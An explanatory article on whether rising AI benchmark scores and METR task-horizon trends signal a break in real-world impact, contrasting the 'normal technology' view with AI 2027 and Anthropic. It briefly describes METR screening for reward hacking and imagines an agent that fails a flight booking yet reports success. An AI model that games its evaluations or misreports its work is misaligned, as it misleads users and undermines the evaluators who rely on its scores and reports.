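# AI benchmark and task-horizon trends versus real-world impact as evidence of discontinuity

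## What do benchmarks measure, what counts as impact, and what would be a discontinuity?

Researchers track progress in artificial intelligence (AI) mainly through benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as exam questions, programming problems or puzzle games, with a scoring rule for comparing AI models. Scores on many benchmarks have risen fast in the 2020s, and so has the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. People disagree about whether these trends mean that AI is breaking with the pattern of earlier technologies. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, hold that AI is a "normal technology" whose effects will spread over decades, as those of electricity did. Others see growth in measured ability as the earliest reliable sign of a break. The disagreement is partly about words, because "progress", "impact" and "discontinuity"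 can each refer to several quantities, and a number that settles a claim about one quantity may be irrelevant to a claim about another.

### What goes into a score

*The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* describes the basic recipe for a benchmark as splitting a dataset in two, letting developers do anything they like with the training part, and ranking their models on the test part. The ranking compares capability, meaning what a model can do under test conditions, whether or not anyone uses it for that.

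Those conditions include the questions and, on long tasks, the harness, which is the software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated attempts. Changing the harness can change a score substantially. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of turn-based games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra's best score was 62.7% in a standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep, and 99.9% in a harness that preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

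After Astra's launch, its score of 99.9% was widely compared with Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that the two scores came from different harnesses, and that TNW's own launch coverage had made the same mistake. In the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra. That is still a steep rise, but about 37 points of the advertised gap came from the software around the model.

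A score of 99.9% also leaves almost no room for a higher one. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. After that, scores level off even if the models keep improving.

Average scores can also hide differences in reliability, which is how consistently a system succeeds across repeated attempts and changed conditions. Suppose two coding agents (models that carry out many steps on their own) each complete 50% of their tasks. The steady agent always solves the same half and fails the rest, while the erratic agent has an even chance each time it attempts any task. A programmer can learn which tasks to give the steady agent, but has to check everything the erratic one produces. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure consistency across repeated attempts. They run each task several times,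 take the success rate *p*, compute (2*p* − 1)², and average over tasks. The steady agent scores 1 and the erratic agent scores 0. (An agent that fails everything also scores 1, so the result means little without the average success rate.) Their other metrics include whether an agent copes when a tool times out or a user rephrases a request. Across 15 models and two benchmarks, they found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability.

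### From a higher score to a changed workplace

In *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk at a World Bank conference, Narayanan divides the process from a technical advance to its effects into four stages: methods, products, early adoption and adaptation. A hypothetical coding model could go through all four.

The first stage is a gain in capability, as when a laboratory finds a training method that raises a model's share of solved programming problems from 40% to 60%. Benchmarks measure this gain, and the results are available almost at once, often when the model is released. *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) argues that people keep mistaking such results for progress in applications. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% of bar exam takers, but this reveals little about its ability to practise law, because the exam emphasises subject knowledge and neglects skills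 that a standardised test can hardly capture. Reiter (2025) similarly complains in *Benchmarks distract us from what matters* that the field prefers benchmarks that are easy to run and that measure what is easy to measure.

Next a company builds the model into a code editor. Its engineers have to decide which files the model can see, what it can change without approval, and how a programmer reviews the result. Narayanan's measure for products is the uplift study, which compares people working with and without the tool to measure uplift, the gain in speed, quality or success from using AI. Such a study needs programmers, realistic tasks and time to finish them, so its result comes months later, when the model may already have a successor.

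People then choose whether to use the editor. Surveys can measure who uses it, for how long and for what, but the results depend heavily on the question. Narayanan's talk contrasted a headline figure of 40% of American adults using generative AI with an estimate that it accounted for 0.5 to 3.5% of work hours. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, add that almost a year after "thinking" models appeared in ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. GPT-5 then switched between models automatically, and this product change dramatically increased use of a capability that was already available.

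Last, organisations change how they work. If a firm's programmers start producing code twice as fast, the code may pile up awaiting review. The firm may have to rebuild its testing, change who can approve a release, and hire different people. Narayanan compares this to the electrification of factories, which also required changes to organisations and business models. Evidence of this change comes from economic indicators, including ones as narrow as a single firm's output per worker, and can take years to appear.

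Deployed impact is the change in real work or events that results from using AI. It begins only once people use the product, and much of it may not come until work is reorganised. The evidence available soonest bears least directly on what most people want to know. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* describes usage and impact data as "laggier and harder to measure, but generally more meaningful".

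### Three breaks that are easy to confuse

Any technology offers the same choice of measures. AI Impacts, a research group that has studied the history of technology for clues about AI, uses the cotton gin as an example in *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*. One could measure the cotton ginned per minute under perfect laboratory conditions, the cotton ginned per worker per day in actual use, or the cost of producing a dollar's worth of ginned cotton. A new machine might greatly improve the laboratory measure but barely lower the cost.

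A discontinuity is a departure from a measure's earlier trend, either a sudden jump in level or a lasting rise in the rate of change. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, substantially updated in 2020) uses the word only for jumps and notes changes of rate separately.

For AI a convenient measure of capability is the 50% time horizon: the length of task, in skilled-human time, at which a model's predicted success rate is one half. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found it doubling roughly every seven months, according to The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026). With a horizon of *H*₀ at the start, the trend after *t* months is

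*H*(*t*) = *H*₀ × 2^(*t*/7).

A jump in capability would be a new model that is far above this curve, after which growth might well continue at the old pace. A lasting rise in the growth rate would be a drop in the doubling time, say from seven months to four, that persists over several models. A break in impact would be a departure from trend in a different measure, such as the number of working features a team of programmers delivers in a month.

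Steady exponential growth involves neither a jump in capability nor a rise in its growth rate, however steep it looks on a linear chart. The task horizon takes seven months to go from one hour to two, and also seven months to go from 16 hours to 32. Each doubling adds more hours than the last, but the doubling time stays the same, so the points lie on a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and anyone could have extended that line in advance.

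Whether a jump counts as a discontinuity depends on which past trend one extends. Assuming a linear or exponential trend, AI Impacts found eleven jumps in the tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest ships, each equal to between ten and a hundred years of progress on the earlier trend. With a hyperbolic curve, which steepens faster than an exponential, there were no jumps of more than ten years.

### Measuring a jump in years

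The years in that result come from a method for comparing jumps across technologies with no common unit. AI Impacts calculates how long the earlier trend would have taken to make the same progress, then subtracts the time that actually passed. In its example, a measure stands at 600 units and grows by two units a year. Five years later, a new development takes it to 800. The 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

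The same steps work for an exponential trend if one counts doublings. Suppose the best model has a horizon of one hour and the trend is a doubling every seven months. Seven months later, a new model has a horizon of eight hours instead of the expected two. Going from one hour to eight takes three doublings, or 21 months at the trend rate. Only seven months have passed, so the model is 14 months ahead of trend. In general, the lead is the doubling time multiplied by the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the actual horizon to the expected one, here 7 × log₂(8/2) = 14 months.

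AI Impacts counted a jump as moderate if it equalled at least ten years of progress at the previous rate, and as large if it equalled at least a hundred. On a trend that doubles every seven months, a result four times higher than expected is only 14 months ahead, too little to make the group's list. Ten years on that trend is about 17 doublings, so a model would have to beat expectations by a factor of roughly 145,000 to count as even a moderate jump. Book production in Western Europe doubled every 104 years until shortly after the invention of the printing press, so a fourfold jump on that trend would have equalled 208 years of progress and counted as large.

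A ten-year threshold can miss a jump of one or two years, which would matter a great deal to anyone planning around AI. Some of the group's findings on AI are therefore less reassuring than they first look. The group found no jump of more than ten years in the ratings of the best chess programs between 1984 and 2018. It also found none in image recognition from AlexNet, the neural network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, but it had only two years of earlier contest results to go on.

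A change in the growth rate takes longer to recognise because at first it looks like a small jump. If the doubling time falls from seven months to four, models are nine months ahead of the old trend after a year and 18 months ahead after two. A single model 14 months ahead could therefore be a one-off jump or the result of about 19 months of faster growth. AI Impacts generally waited for a second surprise in a row before treating a faster pace as the new trend. The change eventually became unmistakable in book production, where the doubling time fell from 104 years to 43.

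Jumps were also more common in product features than in measures closer to a product's purpose. Of the 38 trends AI Impacts examined, 16 were features, such as the size of ships or the height of buildings, and 13 of those contained a jump of at least ten years. Six were closer to a product's purpose, such as cotton ginned per person per day. Two of those contained a jump, and neither jump was large. Nuclear weapons were about seven thousand years ahead of trend in energy per weight of explosive, but the group could not clearly establish any progress in cost-effectiveness. Penicillin produced no jump of more than ten years in American deaths from syphilis. These proportions deserve little weight, because the group deliberately picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps and because six is a tiny sample. Still, a coding score looks more like a feature than a measure of purpose, so a jump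 in coding scores is poor grounds for assuming a jump in how well AI serves its purpose.

### How a smooth curve could produce a break

Conversely, impact can break from its trend while capability stays on its own. Suppose a certain kind of bug takes a programmer an hour to fix. She can hand it to a model, but she needs 30 minutes to check the result, and if the fix is wrong she does the job herself. With a success rate of *p*, her expected time is 30 + 60 × (1 − *p*) minutes, which is less than an hour only when *p* exceeds one half. For a typical one-hour task, that happens when the model's 50% time horizon passes one hour. Until then, using the model saves her no time, however often its horizon doubles. Afterwards the saving grows with each better model, reaching 24 minutes per bug at a success rate of 90%. Her output therefore starts to rise when the horizon passes one hour, even though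 the capability trend doesn't change at that date.

It is much less clear how sharp the bend would be across a whole team or trade. Bugs differ in how long they take to fix and how hard the fixes are to check, so their thresholds differ too, and the bend would be more gradual unless much of the work lies close to the same threshold. Crossing a threshold may also have no effect for a while, because the code editor, the programmer's habits and the firm's release rules still have to change. Narayanan and Kapoor call capability thresholds "necessary but not always sufficient conditions for impact".

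Benchmarks are meant to measure capability, so their scores could reveal either a jump in capability or a lasting rise in its growth rate, as long as the harness stays the same, the test has not saturated and the tasks require the ability in question. A break in impact is harder to infer from scores, because doing so requires knowing where the thresholds lie and how quickly products, people and organisations respond once a model crosses one. The two camps disagree about whether anyone knows enough about this to treat a rising curve as an early warning of one.

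## What does each side say a rising benchmark curve shows?

Narayanan and Kapoor make two arguments that readers often conflate. The first is that benchmark scores overstate how useful AI systems are. The second is that organisations would take decades to absorb AI even if the scores were a perfect guide. Either argument could be wrong even if the other is right. Slow adoption would still delay the effects of AI if a benchmark measured professional skill very well. If adoption turned out to be quick, bad benchmarks would only mean that the effects come a few years later than the scores suggest.

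### What the bar exam leaves out

Narayanan and Kapoor's standard example of progress in methods that people mistake for progress in applications is GPT-4's reported top-10% score on the bar exam. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they discount the score because the exam rewards retrieving and applying memorised information, which is what language models do best. Narayanan also said in his World Bank talk that a lawyer's job isn't to answer bar exam questions all day.

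Human lawyers don't spend their days on exam questions either, yet the exam helps decide who may practise. It works for people because someone who can recall the law of contract has normally also spent years at law school, can tell when a client is holding something back, and remembers what the judge said earlier in the week. The examiners needn't test any of this. According to an article in Communications of the ACM, test makers develop exams for people by trying out candidate questions on a sample of human students. Those trials help them interpret a human score, but not the score of a test taker that can recall the law without having those other abilities.

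The essay argues that in other professions too, the easier a task is to turn into a benchmark, the less it tends to resemble the complex, contextual work that professionals do. *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary that Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed in draft, quotes this passage and its example from programming, where even respected benchmarks leave out much of real software engineering so that a computer can do the scoring. Automatic scoring needs a question that contains all the relevant information and a rule for recognising a right answer, as in "Fix this function so that it passes these tests." The instruction "Write back to the client about the delay" provides neither, because a good reply depends on what a partner promised her last month and how much the firm wants to keep her.

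The newsletter Understanding AI points out that METR's tasks, like those in most AI benchmarks, are well defined, self-contained and easy to verify. People at work often have to figure out what needs doing, and may disagree afterwards about whether the result was good. *Harder Than the Task* (2026) compared existing benchmarks with a taxonomy of how organisations structure work and found that the benchmarks covered organisational conditions only patchily.

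This is a good argument against reading a score as a level of professional skill, but a much weaker one against reading a rise in scores as improvement. A test that leaves out half of a job can still track progress at the whole job if the tested and untested skills improve together. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Compass and certificate* describes such a benchmark as a bad thermometer and a good compass. In one case it gives, models faced a fresh and harder set of questions from the same task, and their scores fell but their ranking held. The lab adds that this proves only that rankings can survive, since developers who train for a particular test can distort its ranking too. So although the bar exam gives no reason to think that GPT-4 is a top-10% lawyer, a model that scores higher on it may still be better at legal work.

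Even a benchmark made up of the right tasks can hide poor reliability. Narayanan and Kapoor call this the capability-reliability gap, and Rabanser and colleagues later set out to measure it. The gap matters more as jobs get longer. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time, and can't recover from a mistake, will finish a 20-step job correctly only 82% of the time. To finish 99% of such jobs correctly, it would need to get 99.95% of the steps right.

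The same arithmetic also applies when reliability improves. If the error rate per step falls from 1% to 0.1%, the success rate on the 20-step job rises from 82% to 98%, and someone who had to check the tool constantly can mostly leave it alone. The reliability gap is a good reason to expect a delay, but we can't infer the length of the delay from it.

### Speed limits outside the model

The argument about pace starts with users, who need time to learn what the system is good for. Hospitals and banks wait for a track record, and organisations have to change who does what. Some changes also need new laws or coordination among many parties, which better technology doesn't supply. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* gives the example of air traffic control, which still runs on technology from the middle of the twentieth century although the harm from failing to modernise is obvious.

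Rozenshtein, Curl and colleagues (2026) discuss a report by Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan, which claims that the structure of the legal profession will keep AI from making legal services dramatically cheaper any time soon. Part of the reason given is that competition in law is so strong that productivity gains feed an arms race. If both sides in a lawsuit can draft twice as many motions for the same money, each also has twice as many to answer, and the client's bill may not fall at all. A model could therefore do well on the bar exam, and even be a superb lawyer, without making lawsuits much cheaper.

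Narayanan and Kapoor also dispute the common claim that people are adopting AI at record speed. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, but the guide points out that a year later it apparently had only 200 million. A survey by the American Medical Association found that most doctors used AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. These figures are old by the standards of the field and predate the coding agents of 2026, but they show how much estimates of adoption depend on the statistic chosen.

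Slow adoption may also hold back capability. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, needed three hours of play against itself to become better at chess than any human in history. Self-driving cars took more than two decades because their developers could only collect the necessary data on real roads, and each improvement let the cars drive in slightly harder conditions. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Narayanan says that AI systems can learn to handle unusual cases, but will often have to do so while performing real tasks in real organisations. If most work is more like driving than like chess, laboratories will eventually run out of skills they can teach AI systems without deploying them in real workplaces.

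### What if the system needs no reorganisation?

*Lab vs. Life* raises the possibility that AI could adapt itself to the job, whereas factories had to change to suit the electric motor. A firm can hire a remote bookkeeper without reorganising. It gives her a login, and she reads the old files and asks her colleagues when she gets stuck. If an AI system could do the same, the firm could replace her with it, and its usual process for new staff would handle most of the adoption. Not every firm would have to do this, because start-ups, lightly regulated countries, or companies as lax about rules as Uber was about taxi laws could move first and outcompete more cautious rivals.

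The speed limits don't apply to some uses. Kapoor noted in a May 2026 follow-up to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay that an attacker can do harm without waiting for any organisation to adopt anything. For these uses, he and Narayanan instead consider whether a new capability helps attackers more than defenders and how well societies can prepare. Cyberattacks could therefore increase abruptly soon after a jump in capability, even if they are right about law firms.

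They reply that the bookkeeper is easy to slot in because she has the very skills that AI systems lack. Much of the knowledge in an organisation is unwritten, including how things are done and whom to ask. A system would have to learn this on the job, as she does, and somebody would have to pay for its mistakes. Liability, regulation and ordinary commercial caution would keep people in charge of specifying and checking the work. These limits lie outside the model, so improving its design doesn't remove them. Kapoor and Narayanan (2025) make a similar argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which loosely means AI that can do most of what people can do. In *AGI is not a milestone*, they deny that any capability threshold will lead to sudden impacts, arguing that even after a system had reached an agreed threshold, its effects would depend on many complementary innovations.

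In the Asterisk conversation, Ajeya Cotra, who works on forecasting AI, questions the part about learning on the job. A system might learn general skills in fields where data is easy to collect, such as programming, and apply them in fields where it isn't, such as booking travel. Experienced people do this when they change employers. Much of the dispute depends on whether AI systems will do it well enough, which is an empirical question.

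The rest of the reply, about liability and caution, is convincing for the systems of 2025 but less so for the system in the objection. A human bookkeeper also makes mistakes, and somebody supervises her and carries the liability, yet firms take on people like her within weeks. If an AI system matched her at learning and at knowing when to ask, it isn't clear why extending those arrangements to it would take decades. Regulation might still slow adoption in medicine or banking, but probably not in every trade and country.

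Narayanan and Kapoor more or less accept this. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025) is a joint statement they wrote with three of the people who wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and soon far surpass humans. The statement defines "strong AGI" as systems that learn, adapt, work autonomously and coordinate at least as well as top humans. It says that if developers build and deploy strong AGI within the next decade, the normal-technology view will have failed or stopped being useful. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect this, because they think building such a system would itself require slow feedback from the real world. But the concession makes their argument about pace depend on a claim about capability, so they can't treat capability trends as irrelevant.

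### Why watch capability at all?

The capability-trend view has two prominent sources. The AI Futures Project, a research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027* in April 2025 as a narrative about a fictional company called OpenBrain. *When AI builds itself*, by staff at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, followed in June 2026. Both start from a premise that few people dispute, which is that AI systems must have new abilities before those abilities can cause a break in impact. Narayanan's four stages also begin with capability.

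Capability gains can come before real-world effects without being a good predictor of them. To use capability as an early warning, we need some idea of how often a gain leads to a large effect, and how soon. Impact can also depart from its trend without any new capability, as the jump in use of "thinking" models after GPT-5's launch suggests.

Another reason to watch capability is that conclusive data on impact may arrive too late for governments to act on it. Anthropic says the length of tasks that models can complete has recently been doubling about every four months. At that rate, it would grow 64-fold during a two-year study of how AI affects a profession. Institutions also move slowly. Anthropic would like the world to have the option of a verifiable pause in AI development, and notes that earlier arms-control regimes took decades to build.

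This shows that early information would be valuable, but not that benchmarks provide it. Narayanan and Kapoor respond to the same uncertainty by favouring general resilience over preparing for particular forecasts. They argue that benefits and harms come about when people deploy AI, which leaves many points at which to step in. Their guide cites Kokotajlo himself as an example. In 2021 he published a forecast of the years up to 2026, and they call its predictions about the technology "eerily accurate". His predictions about the effects on society mostly didn't even get the direction right, as he conceded in a podcast with one of them. He is only one forecaster, but his record is the one people most often cite in favour of extrapolating trends.

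Proponents also argue that the trend is too broad to be a quirk of one test. Anthropic reports that scores on SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can fix a reported bug in a real open-source codebase, went from the low single digits to saturation in two years. It also reports that scores on CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data, went from roughly 20% in 2024 to saturation fifteen months later. Anthropic says every capability it can measure has followed the same curve, including code quality and success on open-ended tasks.

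The words "it can measure" matter because developers train models on tasks that a computer can check, for much the same reason that researchers build benchmarks out of them. If progress is fast on such tasks and slow on everything else, a hundred benchmarks will rise together without showing the slow progress elsewhere. The open-ended tasks are a partial exception, since they come from real work by Anthropic's staff, but a Claude model judges whether Claude succeeded. Agreement among many benchmarks makes it unlikely that a rise comes from one leaked answer key or one badly written test, but it is not evidence about the kinds of work that all the benchmarks leave out.

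### A threshold inside the laboratory

A steady curve can still lead to a discontinuity if something changes when it reaches a certain level. *AI 2027* places that change at the point when AI systems can do AI research. It predicts continuous progress that accelerates dramatically once AIs fully automate that research. Anthropic calls the end point recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human help.

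Amdahl's law, a formula from computing that Anthropic also mentions, shows how a gradual change could have such an effect. If AI takes over a share *f* of the work and does it *s* times as fast as people did, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*).

When the AI's part takes almost no time, the speedup is close to 1/(1 − *f*), where *f* is the share of the work that is automated. Automating half of the work doubles the pace, automating 90% multiplies it by ten, and automating 99% multiplies it by a hundred. Going from 90% to 99% therefore speeds up the work tenfold, as much as the first 90 points did. If *f* climbed steadily, the gains would be modest for a long time and then very large.

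AI companies also face few of the barriers that slow adoption elsewhere, because they build the tool, use it themselves and need no customer's permission. Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. This is a company's account of its own product, and it measures code rather than research progress. Still, it is an example of very fast adoption in an organisation that had strong reasons to adopt.

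The formula is just as useful to a sceptic, because it shows that the work AI doesn't speed up limits the overall gain. If researchers spend 5% of their time waiting for experiments to finish on scarce chips, no improvement in AI's skill can make the whole process more than 20 times as fast. Human review has already become a bottleneck of this kind at Anthropic as its staff produced more code. The company also admits that Claude remains much worse than people at choosing which goals to pursue. But it argues that most AI progress comes from scaling something up, finding out what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. Judgment about research may be one more skill that models lack for a while and then acquire. Even if they never acquire it, people who only set directions could direct far more work than before.

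Anthropic considers whether its exponential trends are really S-curves, which rise steeply and then flatten. It thinks this is unlikely because the curve hasn't bent yet. That is weaker evidence than it looks, since an S-curve is almost indistinguishable from an exponential well before its midpoint.

On AI's effects outside the laboratory, Anthropic's position is surprisingly close to Narayanan and Kapoor's. Anthropic expects bottlenecks to still set the pace of change for most people, even if AI research becomes fully automated. More intelligence can't reveal what a drug does over decades of use or bring forward an election. *AI 2027* predicts a much faster transformation after strong AGI.

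The obvious objection is that nobody knows where the threshold is. We could calculate one for the programmer and her bug-fixing model because the example specified how long she needed to check a fix and how much she would lose from a wrong one. No one has comparable figures for AI research, let alone for whole professions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) concludes that the field has no models with validated parameters for predicting changes in society from technical capability, and that it is hard even to predict a developer's productivity from a model's coding ability. Anthropic likewise acknowledges that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, so it uses data from inside the company.

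But an unknown threshold could be near or far, so someone who doesn't know how scores translate into effects can neither predict a break soon nor rule one out. Narayanan and Kapoor seem to recognise this. They plan to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project for testing AI agents, into an early-warning system that identifies when agents have crossed the thresholds for transformative effects in various fields. They present the project as a way to understand the present rather than predict the future, but an early-warning system for capability thresholds makes little sense unless capability gives some warning of those effects.

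### How *AI 2027*'s forecasts have fared

*AI 2027* made specific predictions for 2025, and Lifland (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, checks them in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. Lifland estimates that the numerical measures progressed at roughly 65% of the predicted pace overall, and that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule.

The 65% depends on the averaging method. Seven of the fifteen numerical predictions concerned computing power, and Lifland didn't want these to dominate, so he averaged within categories first. This gave between 58% and 66%. Averaging the individual predictions gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. He considers those worse indicators, so he didn't choose the most favorable method.

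Progress on SWE-bench Verified, a version of SWE-bench, was much slower than the group had expected. The scenario had the best score rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It reached 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. The result for time horizons was more ambiguous. The 80% time horizon, the length of coding task at which a model is likely to succeed four times out of five, moved at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the group's April 2025 model. The graph that the group had actually shared contained an error, and compared with that curve the pace was only 0.66. The same measurements therefore put the scenario slightly behind reality or well ahead of it. (OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded its forecast, while its valuation fell short.)

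Uplift in AI research was also behind schedule, mainly because the group had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping researchers in early 2025. METR had since found in a controlled trial that experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI tools. According to a reply to a reader on the AI Futures Project's blog (2026), the lower estimate arguably makes the grade too harsh. Uplift probably did grow during 2025, but only to about the level the group had originally assumed for the start of the year.

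*AI 2027* predicted that personal-assistant agents would struggle to gain widespread use, and that agents in general would be impressive in theory but unreliable in practice. Lifland judges both predictions broadly right, with coding agents perhaps a little more reliable than expected. He found fewer signs that AI was good at the parts of AI research other than coding. The race between companies was also closer than predicted, with the leader ahead by at most two months instead of three to nine.

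If progress continued at 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, the scenario's takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. Lifland expects computing power and research staff to grow more slowly in future, and so adjusts the range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The three *AI 2027* authors who later signed the joint statement had already moved their personal forecasts back. Their median dates for strong AGI were 2028, 2031 and 2031 when the scenario came out, and 2030, 2035 and 2033 by the time of the statement.

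Forecasters rarely publish checkable predictions and then grade them in public, and these predictions have a respectable record on where the technology was heading in the near term. They are a much weaker test of the capability-trend view, because the graded ones mostly concern scores, computing power and what agents were like in 2025. The scenario's distinctive claim, that automated research leads to a takeoff, was not yet due for grading. Lifland thinks that even at the end of 2026 it will be hard to be very confident about whether a takeoff will begin in 2027.

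Narayanan and Kapoor would also have predicted several of the successes, such as agents that are impressive in theory but unreliable in practice, a description that closely matches their essay.

### When does a fact favour one side?

A fact favours a hypothesis over its rival only if the hypothesis made that fact more likely. Bayes' theorem gives the size of the effect. Write *H* for the hypothesis that AI will cause a break in impact within ten years, *N* for the alternative that its effects will be gradual, and *E* for a new piece of evidence. Then

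P(*H* | *E*) = P(*H*) × P(*E* | *H*) / [P(*H*) × P(*E* | *H*) + P(*N*) × P(*E* | *N*)].

Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone gives *H* a probability of 20%. She then learns that AI systems have saturated a well-known benchmark. She would have expected this with probability 0.95 if a break is coming and 0.90 if it isn't. Her new probability for *H* is 0.19 / (0.19 + 0.72), or about 21%. However spectacular the result, she has almost no reason to change her mind, because she would have expected it almost as strongly without a break.

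She might instead see evidence that she would expect with probability 0.6 if a break is coming and 0.2 if it isn't. Her probability of a break would then be 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.16), or 43%. This second fact was less likely than the first on either hypothesis, but it has a much greater effect because it was three times as likely if a break is coming as if it isn't.

Ten saturated benchmarks, each with likelihoods of 0.95 and 0.90, would together raise her estimate from 20% to 30% if they were independent. They aren't, because one new model can saturate several benchmarks at once and its developers may have trained it on similar tasks. After hearing about the first few, she should expect the rest. A single surprise in the other direction would change her estimate more than a single saturated benchmark. If the benchmark she expected to be saturated under either hypothesis stayed unsaturated, the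 likelihoods would be 0.05 and 0.10, and her estimate would drop from 20% to 11%.

The joint statement, published in November 2025, records what both camps expected in advance. It grew out of a two-day workshop that July, where several of the authors looked for strongly held disagreements about the near term and were surprised to find none. Kapoor and colleagues all believed that most existing benchmarks would saturate within a few years. They thought it possible that by 2027 or 2028 AI systems, perhaps even a single system, would outscore the best human experts on every capability benchmark in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 or Gemini 2.5. They thought the same could happen even on ARC-AGI-3. GPT-6 Astra's score of 99.9% on that benchmark, in the more generous of its two harnesses, was therefore little evidence for one camp over the other.

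They also agreed that they wouldn't be very surprised if, at the end of 2029, AI systems still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website. They expected high scores on benchmark versions of such tasks, but thought that rare errors would be hard to eliminate. A travel agent might choose an inconvenient departure time, whereas an AI system might get lost in the website, fail to book anything and then report that it had booked the flight. Neither a bungled booking nor a saturated benchmark proves whether AI is a normal technology.

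Calling an outcome "possible", or not being surprised by it, is compatible with a range of probabilities, and the statement gives none. If one camp had privately put saturation by 2028 at 90% and the other at 50%, saturation would slightly favour the first camp. Still, given the statement, neither camp can treat these outcomes as a refutation of the other.

Narayanan and Kapoor apply much the same rule to themselves. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* tells readers who became more sympathetic after the disappointing launch of GPT-5 that they may have misunderstood the thesis. The thesis predicts slow effects even if capability advances quickly, so a weak release doesn't support it and a breakthrough doesn't count against it. This is consistent, but if benchmark news, good or bad, is as likely on their view as on its rival, they can't claim support from it. They also decline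 to describe the world of 2035 or 2045, because they consider such scenarios meaningful only within the opposing worldview, and this leaves fewer predictions that could prove them wrong.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect that for at least the next 50 years there will be many jobs in which humans outperform the best AI systems, while *AI 2027* says AI companies will more likely than not automate AI research and achieve superintelligence within a decade. *AI 2027* treats RE-Bench and HCAST, which contain AI research and software tasks, as important evidence of how close AI is to automating AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor think benchmarks like these have poor construct validity, meaning that they don't really measure the ability they are meant to measure. Rising scores on RE-Bench can't settle who is right about what the benchmarks measure, since both camps expect scores to rise. A matching rise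 in how fast laboratories make discoveries would be much better evidence, because it is more likely if *AI 2027* is right about what the scores mean.

Reliable success at ordinary errands would also be informative, even though failure isn't. According to a commenter on *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan has said he would significantly change his assessment if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. He and Kapoor argue that recursive self-improvement wouldn't lead to superintelligence, because the main obstacles lie outside the technology. But they add in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that it is more likely to be wrong if someone achieves recursive self-improvement.

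## How is a task horizon calculated, and how fast is it growing?

RE-Bench and HCAST, the test suites that *AI 2027* treats as important evidence, also supply many of the tasks behind METR's time horizons. The Star reported that the time horizon doubles every seven months, while Anthropic says about every four. Both are fair readings of METR's data, and a third reading gives three months. The estimates differ because they are based on different sets of models and tasks.

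### From a stopwatch to a curve

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) proposed the task horizon because the real-world meaning of benchmark scores was unclear. A rise from 40% to 60% on a set of programming problems shows that a model has improved, but not how hard the problems were. The paper therefore measures a task's difficulty by the time a skilled person needs to complete it. METR's 2025 blog post about the work, which has the same title, reports that this time strongly predicts whether a model will succeed, and suggests that agents have more trouble stringing many actions together than carrying out any single one.

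METR starts with tasks that a person or a model can do from written instructions and that a program can score. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes the suite METR introduced in January 2026, which has 228 tasks in 79 families. Some only require looking up a fact, while others require writing a working function or training a classifier. Each task has to be one coherent piece of work. METR's page of estimates, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, explains that a thousand one-hour maths problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could split them up. A typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers the earlier fixes.

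METR then hires professionals to do the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the models. About four people typically attempt each task. METR excludes failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one, two and four hours give a task length of two hours, compared with an ordinary average of two hours and 20 minutes. For the 29% of tasks without a valid timing, often because too few people succeeded, METR uses an expert's estimate.

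METR next puts each model in a harness, adjusts the harness on a small set of practice tasks, and runs the model six times on each task in a separate test set. Software and human reviewers then look for reward hacking, in which a model gets a passing score without doing what the task intended. Reviewers can change the score of such a run, but they can't tell whether the model would have succeeded without cheating. If a model cheats often, its horizon therefore depends heavily on how METR scores those runs.

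The last step is to fit a curve. If *t* is the human time for a task and *p* is a model's chance of success, METR assumes that

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* log₂ *t*.

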